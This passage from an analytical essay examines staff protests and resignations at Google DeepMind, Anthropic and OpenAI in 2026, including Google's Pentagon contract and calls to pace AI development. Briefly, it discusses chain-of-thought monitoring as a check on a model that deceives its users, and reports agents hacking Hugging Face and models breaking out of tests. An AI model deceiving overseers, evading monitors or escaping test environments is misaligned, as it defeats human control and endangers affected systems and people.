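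On 18 March the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. A former official told the newspaper the brief had added to their concern that Google could back out again. This gives some support, though only from an unnamed source, to Turner's belief that he made the Pentagon hesitate. It is less clear whether the hesitation helped his cause. Officials who feared that Google would back out had a reason to look elsewhere, but they also had a reason to insist on a contract like the one they got in April, which gave Google no say in how they used its models.

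#### Reassurances from management

Turner says that throughout March, senior managers told him not to worry, saying Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. In a memo to several of them, he argued that Google would give way, citing its many government contracts, its exposure to competition cases and its record of complying with the government when less was at stake.

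Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who would resign in October, described similar reassurances in April. She told Bloomberg that management had mainly responded to staff by encouraging them to trust leaders to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she added, as The Next Web reported. Her account is weaker than Turner's because she described a request for trust, not a promise never to sign, but it makes it more likely that he described the general attitude correctly.

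Over lunch on 17 March, Turner suggested that Dean lead a new body to review military contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner messaged Hassabis about his 25-page proposal for that body and for contract language. Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed keen but said he would not hear back for months. Turner replied that the Pentagon had given its AI suppliers until 8 July to accept the new terms, so Google might sign well before then. He never received an assessment.

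#### The letter to Pichai

In the last days before the agreement, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted their warning that AI systems "can centralize power and that they do make mistakes". More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories argued that Google could only be sure of avoiding harmful uses by rejecting all classified work. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line but signed because he preferred it to having no line.

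News of the agreement came out on 27 April, the same day Bloomberg reported on the letter. Google confirmed the deal publicly, but Turner writes that the company never announced it to staff and that he learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 p.m.

Fortune (2026) contrasted this outcome with 2018, when a staff revolt helped end Google's work on Maven. The 2026 letter had less than a sixth as many signatures as the one over Maven, and refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier. Google gave up a $9 million contract in 2018, but by April 2026 the government had tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor for insisting on two limits. Far more money was also available, with The Next Web reporting that the Pentagon had asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 financial year.

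Turner blames Dean in particular because he thinks Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He infers that Dean never made the threat, since otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. This inference is weak because Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused the limits he proposed, so Dean could have threatened to leave and Google could still have signed a contract without them.

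### The reported terms

The agreement is not public, but journalists have reported several of its terms. It permits use for "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over lawful operations. The parties agree that the Pentagon "should not" use the models for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, and the clause ends with the words "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Turner quotes these terms from a press report. The BBC's October report, republished by Kahawatungu as *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military*, has the same wording for the clause on surveillance and weapons.

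The wording of that clause is weak in two ways. First, it says "should not", which lawyers normally use to advise against something, rather than "shall not", which they use to forbid it. Turner concludes that the clause is not binding. Google could point out that "the parties agree" to it, but Google is denied a veto, so it is difficult to see what the company could do if the Pentagon ignored the advice. Second, the phrase about appropriate oversight is ambiguous. It may apply only to autonomous weapons, or it may also allow domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight.

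Turner calls these terms weaker than OpenAI's. That is true for surveillance, where OpenAI's amended contract uses "shall not" and mentions personal data bought from commercial sources. The comparison is less simple for weapons, because OpenAI's clause binds the Pentagon only where law or policy already requires human control. Google's clause has no such condition and expressly covers target selection, so its limit is broader, but it is probably not binding.

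Under the term about filters, Google has agreed to help loosen its model's refusals, and the reported wording leaves open whether it may reject a particular request. If a model declines some requests by default, those refusals are among the few limits that still work when the supplier cannot see how its customer uses the model. The term could still be harmless, since military users can have good reasons to want fewer refusals.

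Enforcement would also depend on the type of contract. Ordinary federal contracts come with standard clauses and a standard way of resolving disputes. Lawfare, a legal publication, noted that the Pentagon reportedly made its AI deals as "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules. If so, the only safeguards and dispute procedures are the ones the parties negotiated. Determining whether Google could enforce the clause on weapons would require seeing the dispute terms as well as the clause.

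### What Google can see

When an ordinary business uses Gemini, its requests go to Google's servers. Google can scan them for forbidden uses, keep records and suspend the customer's account. A military planner cannot use Gemini this way for a secret operation, because the requests would reveal it.

Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside a secure government data centre with no connection back to the company, and that military staff send their requests to those machines. Management had reassured employees that the Pentagon was only getting access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. If Turner is right, that was true but misleading, because most people assume API access lets the provider see the traffic.

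However, he had no inside knowledge of the installation, and Google's statement referred to access "including on Google infrastructure", so Google may run some of the machines itself. Even on a classified network, a company can send engineers with security clearances to inspect records on site, and OpenAI says that its cleared staff remain involved in its own deployment. It is not publicly known whether Google negotiated anything similar. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google "seems" to have limited visibility, which suggests that he was inferring this too.

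Turner's second worry about isolated networks is that a model that had begun to deceive its users would be less likely to be caught there, where it could do great damage. Developers can look for signs of deception by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner expects any credible safety argument from DeepMind to rely heavily on this check. He does not want Google engineers to read military secrets, but he doubts that the armed forces have people trained to do the reading for them. The Pentagon could fix this by training its own monitors, and he hopes it will.

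### Turner's proposal

Turner wrote his proposal in his own time in March. He later published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a version that any AI or cloud company could adopt. The framework covers AI sold to armies, intelligence services, police and immigration agencies, but not ordinary computing and storage. Experts in military and surveillance law reviewed earlier versions.

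It has two standards for how customers may use the company's AI. The first bars its use in any system that selects and attacks targets unless a human exercises appropriate control over each attack. An identifiable person has to form an independent judgement, so a system that produces recommendations faster than anyone can assess them fails the standard even if an officer approves every one. Automatic defences against incoming missiles are exempt. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the BBC that when AI selects hundreds of targets in a short time, it is almost impossible for an operator to check them meaningfully.

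The second standard bars customers from using the AI to profile individuals or assign them risk scores from bulk data, unless those people are already specific subjects of an investigation. Data bought from commercial brokers counts as bulk data. Analysts could still use the AI to study a named suspect or to produce statistics that don't identify anyone.

A seven-member review body would judge contracts against these standards. The chief scientist would appoint four members from AI research, two from the division that sells to government and one outside expert in a field such as the law of war. At Google, the two members from sales would have come from Cloud. Turner included them to make the proposal easier for Cloud to accept, but they would have to stand aside when the body reviewed their own team's deals.

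The body would review any contract that plausibly involved either standard before the company signed it. Turner describes delays as capped at ten days, but in the published version, reviewers get ten business days and can extend that by ten more. If they don't object in time, the company may go ahead. Contracts for work such as translation or maintenance would not have to wait.

The body could object to a contract but not block it. The chief scientist or the chief executive could overrule an objection, but would have to give the body a written explanation. If a majority of members still disagreed, the company would count the case in a yearly report to all staff who work on the relevant AI. The four researchers alone could form that majority. Managers could dissolve the body only after giving staff 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved objections. Turner wanted to prevent a repeat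 of 2025, when Google's leaders removed the company's weapons exclusion and told staff afterwards.

Two smaller provisions would give individual employees some power. Anyone working on a government deployment could ask whether leaders had overruled the body about it, and if the answer was yes, the company could not require them to continue. A member of the body who resigned over how the company had handled an objection would tell staff the general reason, without needing anyone's approval. If Google had adopted the proposal, employees would not have had to learn of such a resignation from a newspaper.

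Under the strictest rule, the company could supply isolated networks only with narrow models, for tasks such as translation, after removing as much as it could of the models' ability to select targets or profile people. Any work that touched the two standards would have to run where the company could monitor it and suspend the service.

### Could it have worked?

The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected the proposal, which rules out "all lawful use" as a standard and would have kept general-purpose Gemini models off isolated networks. It had just blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on much less. Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have refused and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway.

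He answers that Google could have walked away, and suggests that it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic if it had shown independence earlier. His own proposal was probably too late for that, because he was still writing it in mid-March and OpenAI had signed on 27 February. By the spring, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, presented these deals as a sign that the biggest technology firms supported "all lawful use cases". A refusal by Google would have undermined that message but would not have left the Pentagon short of AI.

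Google could have created the review body without the Pentagon's consent. If the body had existed when the agreement came up for signature, its members would probably have objected, since Google was giving up any veto and supplying a general-purpose model to networks it might not be able to monitor. Pichai could then have written an explanation and signed anyway. Up to a year later, staff would have read that their leaders had overruled the body once, but they would not have seen the objection or Pichai's reasons, because the proposal keeps both confidential under legal privilege.

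Employees already knew about the Pentagon deal from the press, so they would have learned little about it from that yearly count, though they would learn more about contracts the press doesn't report. The right to stop working on a deployment might have mattered more to Google than the report, since managers would have had to find people willing to work on a contract their own reviewers had rejected.

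The body could also send an objection to a committee of the company's board, but it would need five of its seven votes for an objection about weapons and six for one about surveillance. If both Cloud members had to stand aside because their team had negotiated the deal, only five voters would remain. Read literally, the rules would then make it impossible to send the board an objection about surveillance. Turner says he included the option of going to the board partly as something to give away in negotiations.

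The proposal also depends heavily on the chief scientist, who appoints the body's members and can remove them. When Turner wrote it, the chief scientist was Dean, who did not want to run the body and left Google in August. Turner had planned for such a departure by having the body's chair inherit the chief scientist's powers. But a chief scientist who agreed with management could appoint members who rarely objected, and the low number of overruled objections in the yearly report would reassure staff.

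### The case for Google

Hassabis has defended Google's military work by arguing that the world has become more dangerous and that nobody can take the survival of democratic values for granted. Turner replies that even someone who thinks democracies need autonomous weapons could offer the Pentagon some uses and withhold others. His logic is sound, but the Pentagon was not offering that choice. Google could either supply its models for any lawful use or not supply them for classified work at all. Someone who shares Hassabis's fears may well prefer the first option. But because seven other companies were willing to supply the Pentagon, Google's decision mattered less than the two men's arguments suggest.

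Hassabis has also questioned whether formal safeguards work. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had once wanted safety arrangements with Google that would not depend on trust. He came to think that a board would probably fail to act rightly "when it came to the crunch", and that principles written years in advance would set the wrong limits. He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would be included when safety questions came up.

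DeepMind's history supports his doubts about boards. Google promised an ethics board in 2014, but there is no public sign that it ever restrained the company. Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with shares and friendships at stake and nobody watching. He adds that Hassabis was involved in the Pentagon deal, yet it contained no binding concession to staff who had raised ethical concerns.

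That result counts against Hassabis, though not conclusively. Turner allows that his presence may have prevented something worse, and earlier drafts of the contract would show whether it did. Without them, the public is being asked to trust Hassabis's judgement with almost no way to check it. Hassabis himself does not seem to think trust inside companies is enough. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, he has proposed a standards body within the US government to oversee frontier developers, modelled on the organisation that supervises American stockbrokers.

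#### The drone-swarm contest

The best evidence for Google's internal checks is a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes even though it counts against his argument. Google had entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, and its proposal was among those that succeeded. On 11 February, it told the government it was withdrawing. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

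The ethics review may not have caused the withdrawal, and the official reason could be true. But Turner accepts the episode as a sign that Google's reviewers can sometimes stop a project, and it suggests that the company will not build everything the Pentagon asks for. It also helps explain how Google could still sign the April agreement. Reviewers can assess a drone-swarm project because they know what the technology is for. Under an agreement for any lawful purpose, they do not know what the Pentagon will do with the model, so they cannot sensibly weigh benefits against harms, which has been Google's general test since 2025.

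### The four resignations

In 2026, four people publicly linked their departures to Google's military work. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android security, announced his resignation in a June letter to colleagues. He confirmed to Business Insider that the letter was genuine, according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He accused management of losing its moral compass and objected that it had quietly abandoned its goal of becoming carbon-neutral. Turner also left in June, and Kirsch and Liguori resigned in October.

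The table sets out the main claim each of them made about Google.

| Person | Main claim | Kind of claim | What would verify it | Google's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayrhofer | Top management made the decision without debating or communicating it inside the company | Report of what he saw | Internal announcements and records of staff meetings before late April | Did not respond to a request for comment |
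| Turner | Managers said Google would not sign, and policy staff never returned an assessment of his proposal | Report of what he saw | His messages with managers, Hassabis and the policy staff | No specific answer known |
| Kirsch | Google's oversight is not good enough for military and classified work | Disagreement about policy, based on a factual premise | The contract and a description of how Google monitors use | It reviews contracts against its usage policies and AI principles |
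| Liguori | Google is no longer true to its stated values, and staff are afraid to say so | Judgement of conscience, with a report about colleagues | Her employment contract, a confidential staff survey and records of complaints | It has channels for concerns and policies against retaliation |

Mayrhofer's complaint about secrecy matches Turner's statement that Google never announced the deal internally. Their agreement is stronger evidence because they worked in different parts of the company. Mayrhofer also claims, in eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, that "none of this is being debated", but DeepMind staff were debating it intensely in February. It would be more accurate to say that management decided without joining that debate, at least where most employees could see.

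His reason for leaving was more personal. Business Today (2026) reported that he described himself as a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for armies engaged in offensive warfare. Under that rule, he would have had to leave even if Google had won excellent terms, so his departure is almost no evidence of the contract's quality. He planned to stay until 31 August to hand over his projects and then to work on privacy and encryption.

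Turner admits in his essay that he had started to think about leaving in February, partly because he might do better safety work elsewhere. He believes he would have stayed only a few more months if Google had not signed the agreement, so it seems to have hastened his departure but not to have been the only cause. His candour about this is a reason to trust the rest of his account a little more.

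Kirsch publicly criticised the agreement for months before he left. While still at DeepMind, he wrote an essay called "Trust is not Governance", which Turner says reached the same conclusion he did about Hassabis's seat at the table. Kirsch also told the BBC that current models are not robust enough for warfare and that he did not think developers had trained them for it. Independent tests on realistic military tasks could check the claim about robustness without anyone seeing the contract. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to direct Project Maven, told the BBC that the philosophy seemed to be to deploy AI as fast and as widely as possible, potentially at the expense of rigorous testing.

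These are good reasons for caution about military AI, but they are not evidence of what the Pentagon has done with Gemini. The American military uses AI to help select targets, through a platform from the defence company Palantir that draws on models from several developers. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* pointed out, however, that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets.

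Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that her doubts began with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to Israel's government and military. Google said in 2024 that Nimbus was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Liguori stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned almost six months later. In her letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and predicted that racing to deploy AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would be "a net evil". That forecast is too broad to verify, but there is little reason to doubt her sincerity, since she had signed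 the April letter and criticised management's reassurances to Bloomberg while still employed at DeepMind.

She also told the BBC that in principle she may not criticise Google for the rest of her life, and that she spoke because she did not regard stating facts as criticism. If Google's contracts contain such a lifelong ban, they resemble the exit agreements that OpenAI abandoned in 2024. Google's reply, as quoted by the BBC, did not mention the ban, but the company could settle the question by publishing its standard terms. In the reply, Google pointed to its internal channels, which may work well for reporting misconduct but do not help an employee who wants to tell the public that a lawful contract is wrong.

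Google's reply also did not address Kirsch's factual premise that the company seems to have no veto and little visibility. A company can review a contract carefully before signing it and still have both problems.

In *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, Paul (2026) named only three people who had left. Turner wrote in July that he knew of only one other person who had resigned over the agreement. The BBC spoke to several people who had left or were leaving, and an unnamed DeepMind employee told the BBC that many who felt strongly had already gone. The true number is probably higher than four, but there is no good public evidence of an exodus.

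### Changes at the top in August

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was handing over his daily responsibilities at DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he told staff AGI felt close and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai. Hassabis planned to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to Fortune's *Sudden shakeup at Google DeepMind* (2026).

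Hassabis gave no sign that military work played a part in his decision to step back from running the laboratory, just over three months after the Pentagon deal. But the decision weakens his argument for staying involved, because he had justified giving up formal safeguards partly by the influence he would have in person. He may still influence Pichai, but influence that depends on one trusted executive can diminish whenever that person changes jobs, and a written safeguard could last longer.

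News that Dean was leaving after 27 years to found a company with several colleagues came out at the same time. According to a report that Turner quotes, Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, but they wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Dean has not publicly attributed his decision to the Pentagon agreement. Turner acknowledges this, but added a note to his essay saying that Dean had now honoured his 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

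The available evidence does not show that Dean left Google to honour his pledge. He no longer works for a company that sells AI to the Pentagon, so his conduct may now be consistent with the pledge. But honouring a pledge means acting because of it, and the only reasons Dean has given are about the attractions of a start-up. Turner had expected Dean's departure to be a disaster for Google. If Dean had tied it to the contract, it would have been the industry's most powerful protest resignation yet. Without that explanation, his departure puts no pressure on Google to change the agreement.

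### The attempt to unionise

In May, between the signing and the first resignations, DeepMind workers called on Google to recognise a union. Paul reported that they hoped to stop the Israeli and American militaries from using their research. They wanted Google to restore its pledge not to make AI for weapons or surveillance, to set up an independent ethics body, and to give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

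Turner's proposal overlaps with these demands but is more modest. His review body would consist mostly of Google's own staff, and employees could refuse work only after leaders had overruled that body. The workers' leverage also differed from Turner's, because a union can organise many people who are individually replaceable, while he relied on a few whom Google could hardly replace.

Union recognition might not get the workers far. A company compelled by British law to recognise a union ordinarily has to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, so Google could recognise one in London and still refuse to discuss which armies it supplies. Workers would have to use their own bargaining power to make Google discuss this, and some of the people most likely to fight for it have left. One current DeepMind employee told the BBC that many more of those who joined for its original mission could follow,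 but that people at the start of their careers were available to replace them.

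## Resignations over products and the pace of development, 2026

In the second week of February 2026, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic, two researchers at rival companies resigned in public. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left for reasons that are much less clear. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, drew a far larger audience than either of them. None of the three was protesting against military work.

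### Sharma's letter and Hitzig's essay

Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic and was proud of it. But he said the world was "in peril" from interconnected crises, and he wanted to write and take a degree in poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* quoted the one sentence that sounded like criticism of his employer, in which he said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions".

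Sharma didn't name a decision, a rule or a person. The sentence could describe a company that betrays its values under pressure or one that struggles but lives up to them. Gizmodo called the threat he described vague and traced his footnote on it to a book about "CosmoErotic Humanism". Confidentiality may have stopped him from saying more, but his published letter contains no claim about Anthropic that anyone could check, so it should hardly change an outsider's view of the company.

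Hitzig, by contrast, objected to a public decision about advertising. In an essay for the New York Times, she pointed out that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, their relationships and their beliefs about God. She feared that advertising built on OpenAI's archive of these confidences could manipulate users "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". Advertising also gives a company a reason to keep people talking longer, and Hitzig thought OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to maximise engagement.

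She predicted manipulation but did not claim that an advertisement had already harmed anyone. Her suspicion about engagement is easier to test, because OpenAI's internal targets and product experiments would show whether the company was rewarding longer conversations. She also wrote that OpenAI "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer". Tom Cunningham, who had left five months earlier, similarly complained that the company's economic research was turning into advocacy.

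Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he would use advertising only as a "last resort". In February 2026 he defended it as a way to pay for free access, though he was responding to Anthropic's Super Bowl commercial against the idea rather than to Hitzig. His defence is reasonable, since many people cannot afford a subscription. But OpenAI could fund free access with advertising and still refuse to let advertisers target people based on what they have confided. A legislature could also require every chatbot company to refuse such targeting without deciding whether AI threatens humanity.

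### Coxon's charge and what he had seen

On 8 September, Coxon, who was 27, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of "gambling with our lives" and of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

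Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* quotes at length the thread in which Coxon distinguished between OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought many people at OpenAI had not internalized the risks. In his view, people at Anthropic understood them but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to be first. Coxon considered this a gamble that no private company should take. He was fairly hopeful that American developers could agree to slow down together, because such agreements had become more feasible after the shock in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He thought preventing a global race might require greater sacrifices, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

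The day after his posts, Coxon gave an interview to Axios. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*).

Although this seems to contradict his first post, both can be true if taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. A company could follow all its own safety rules and still be guilty of what Coxon alleged. His complaint is therefore quite different from that of Jan Leike, who said in 2024 that OpenAI had given his safety team too little computing power. Making OpenAI keep its promises would have helped with the problem Leike described, but it would help much less with the one Coxon described, because a developer that keeps its promises is still racing its rivals.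 Steven Adler had made nearly the same argument as Coxon when he announced his departure from OpenAI in January 2025.

Coxon's statement is also weak evidence that Anthropic had not cut corners. He had been there for four months and did not work on safety, so he might not have noticed if it had.

#### His shares and his dates

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest. Coxon left two months too early to receive any, so he told Mills that he had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". This counts against the suspicion that people warn about dangerous AI to advertise its power. But he kept his OpenAI shares. On 9 November, at Stanford University, he called them "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro", according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). After people ridiculed him, he promised to give the shares'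 full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name.

Coxon attacked both OpenAI and Anthropic, so his OpenAI shares, which gave him a mild reason to attack Anthropic, don't easily explain what he said. He also told reporters he was leaving the industry, and no rival had hired him. His sacrifice is harder to measure because nobody has published the value of his unvested shares. It was probably less painful than that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked most of his family's wealth in 2024.

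Critics disputed Coxon's dates. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post broadly on his side, paddo (2026) noted a report that he had joined Anthropic only in July, and that some critics put his stay at six weeks. If he did join in July, he was roughly four months from vesting, not two. Anthropic could settle this by confirming his start date. A fairer criticism is that his opening post mentioned three years at "both OpenAI and Anthropic", which suggests a longer stay at Anthropic than he had. Whichever dates are right, nearly all his experience was at OpenAI, so his claims about Anthropic's culture deserve less weight than those about OpenAI's.

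Sceptics also found that a Wall Street Journal exclusive quoting him had appeared 18 minutes before his first post. He had evidently arranged the publicity in advance, as people often do for announcements, but this does not affect whether he was right.

#### Hubinger's reply

By the next day Coxon's first post had over 115 million views, and by 13 September it had 169 million. Leike's farewell had reached about 6 million and Sharma's about 1 million. X counts a view each time it displays a post, so the number of people who read each one was smaller.

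Safety researchers had been giving similar warnings for two years, and paddo argues that this one spread because people inside the companies confirmed it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Fortune (2026) reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also publicly backed parts of Coxon's account. Their replies may well have helped the posts spread. The summer's news probably helped too. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*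 (2026) noted that both companies had recently disclosed models breaking out of tests and into real computer systems.

Hubinger confirmed less than some readers assumed. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", about four years away, whereas Hubinger was talking about the next ten years. He also did not accept that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that Hubinger had said Anthropic was not on a path to finding a plan, which is a little stronger than "not clearly on track".

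Still, Coxon's report of what his colleagues believe is unusually well corroborated. Evidence about Leike's computing power took years to accumulate and came mostly from unnamed sources. Hubinger and Marks backed Coxon's report almost at once, under their own names, while working at Anthropic. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is more informative about the company than anything in the original thread. The 10% figure is a personal estimate, and neither man's job gives him a way to measure the chance of human extinction.

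Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He did not name them, so this claim depends on his word.

### The letter from those who stayed

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, staff who planned to stay published a letter on the same subject. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

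On 28 July, the day it came out, the letter had 1,134 signatories, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The total passed 1,200 within two days. In 2024, only one serving employee signed the "Right to Warn" letter about AI risks by name.

The main reason for the difference is probably that signing had become safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did several of his co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Signing a letter that management helped write, and that makes demands only of the government, is not dissent in the way that the Google staff's petition against Pentagon contracts was. Almost a quarter of the signatories nevertheless stayed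 anonymous. Some may have worked at companies whose leaders were less keen, since Meta declined to comment for Gold's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The signatories' comments reveal more than the statement does. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that no actor was willing to stop alone. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* rightly concluded that signing did not mean agreement.

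Albert Hirschman's commentators expect voice, meaning staying and objecting, to carry more information than exit, but in this case the two are closer. The letter showed that more than a thousand employees and leaders at several companies were concerned about the speed of development, which one resignation could not show. But because Gao and Sawyer both had to be able to sign it, the letter contained no accusations. Coxon, writing alone, could say that Anthropic and OpenAI were behaving irresponsibly.

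Objections from staff also have more force when managers think the objectors might leave. Wiblin argued in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (December 2026) that pressure on these companies works partly because they fear that employees will come to see them as "the bad guys" and become harder to keep and replace. The July letter did not threaten resignations. Coxon's last post came closer to doing so, urging researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions instead of staying quiet.

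### Amodei's essay

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely, and proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside AI companies with access comparable to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

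No published evidence shows that Coxon forced Amodei to act. In his essay, Amodei gave two warning signs as his reasons, early indications of self-improving AI and the attack on Hugging Face, according to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. He had signed the July letter, so he already supported having some way to slow development. Altman had said publicly on 28 July that the industry might have to pace itself, and on the day of the essay he wrote that OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. Dated drafts of the essay would show whether Amodei started or changed it after 8 September.

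Coxon more plausibly affected how people received the essay. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto called the essay's timing impeccable because the resignation had already brought safety concerns into the mainstream. That could be true even if Amodei had finished writing the essay in August.

Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reported that Amodei later discussed Coxon with CNN. Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and added that Coxon had called Anthropic "the most responsible player" when he left and was criticising the whole industry. Coxon may have said that privately, but his posts credit Anthropic only with understanding the risks and name it as one of two companies that are not acting responsibly. Amodei was agreeing with a milder criticism than the one Coxon had published.

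They also want different remedies. Coxon raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". This reflects a disagreement about who should decide. According to paddo, Amodei agreed with Coxon to keep control. That is a little unfair, since Amodei's essay asks for coordination with competitors and governments. But only the first step it proposes was in Anthropic's power, and that step leaves the company free to set its own speed while evaluators watch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, and added that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

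On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon stood with protesters outside its headquarters and said the company should refuse to let its models build their own successors. He accused it of planning to start as early as 2027, and warned of highly dangerous systems by the end of that year. His forecast has a date, so it will be easier to judge than Sofia Liguori's October warning about AI agents, which had none.

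### Former employees before the New York City Council

Three people who had resigned from different companies testified at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Coxon told members it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs". Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, asked for more transparency and slower development. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon agreement, but he warned the council about misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. When Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked about competition with China, he said the country was racing "to build and grow our own adversary here at home".

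Most of this was forecasting, and presenting a forecast to legislators does not make it more reliable. William Saunders's 2024 testimony to the US Senate about weak security at OpenAI was more useful because investigators could check it.

The hearing was more valuable for putting the companies under oath. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case, and none of them could. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she did not know and it did not matter whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Less than four weeks earlier, Hubinger had volunteered a figure on X. The council learned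 less about the size of the risk from four corporate witnesses than it could have from his post, although a company has good reasons not to adopt one employee's guess as its official estimate.

Members also asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer, who was under oath, replied that she had not been involved and did not know whether that was the reason, but said OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. To learn the reason, the council would have to question whoever dismissed the researchers.

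KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quoted Dwyer as saying that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Legislators could ask OpenAI to make that case before it trains its next model.

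## Legal protection for staff who speak out, 2024 to 2026

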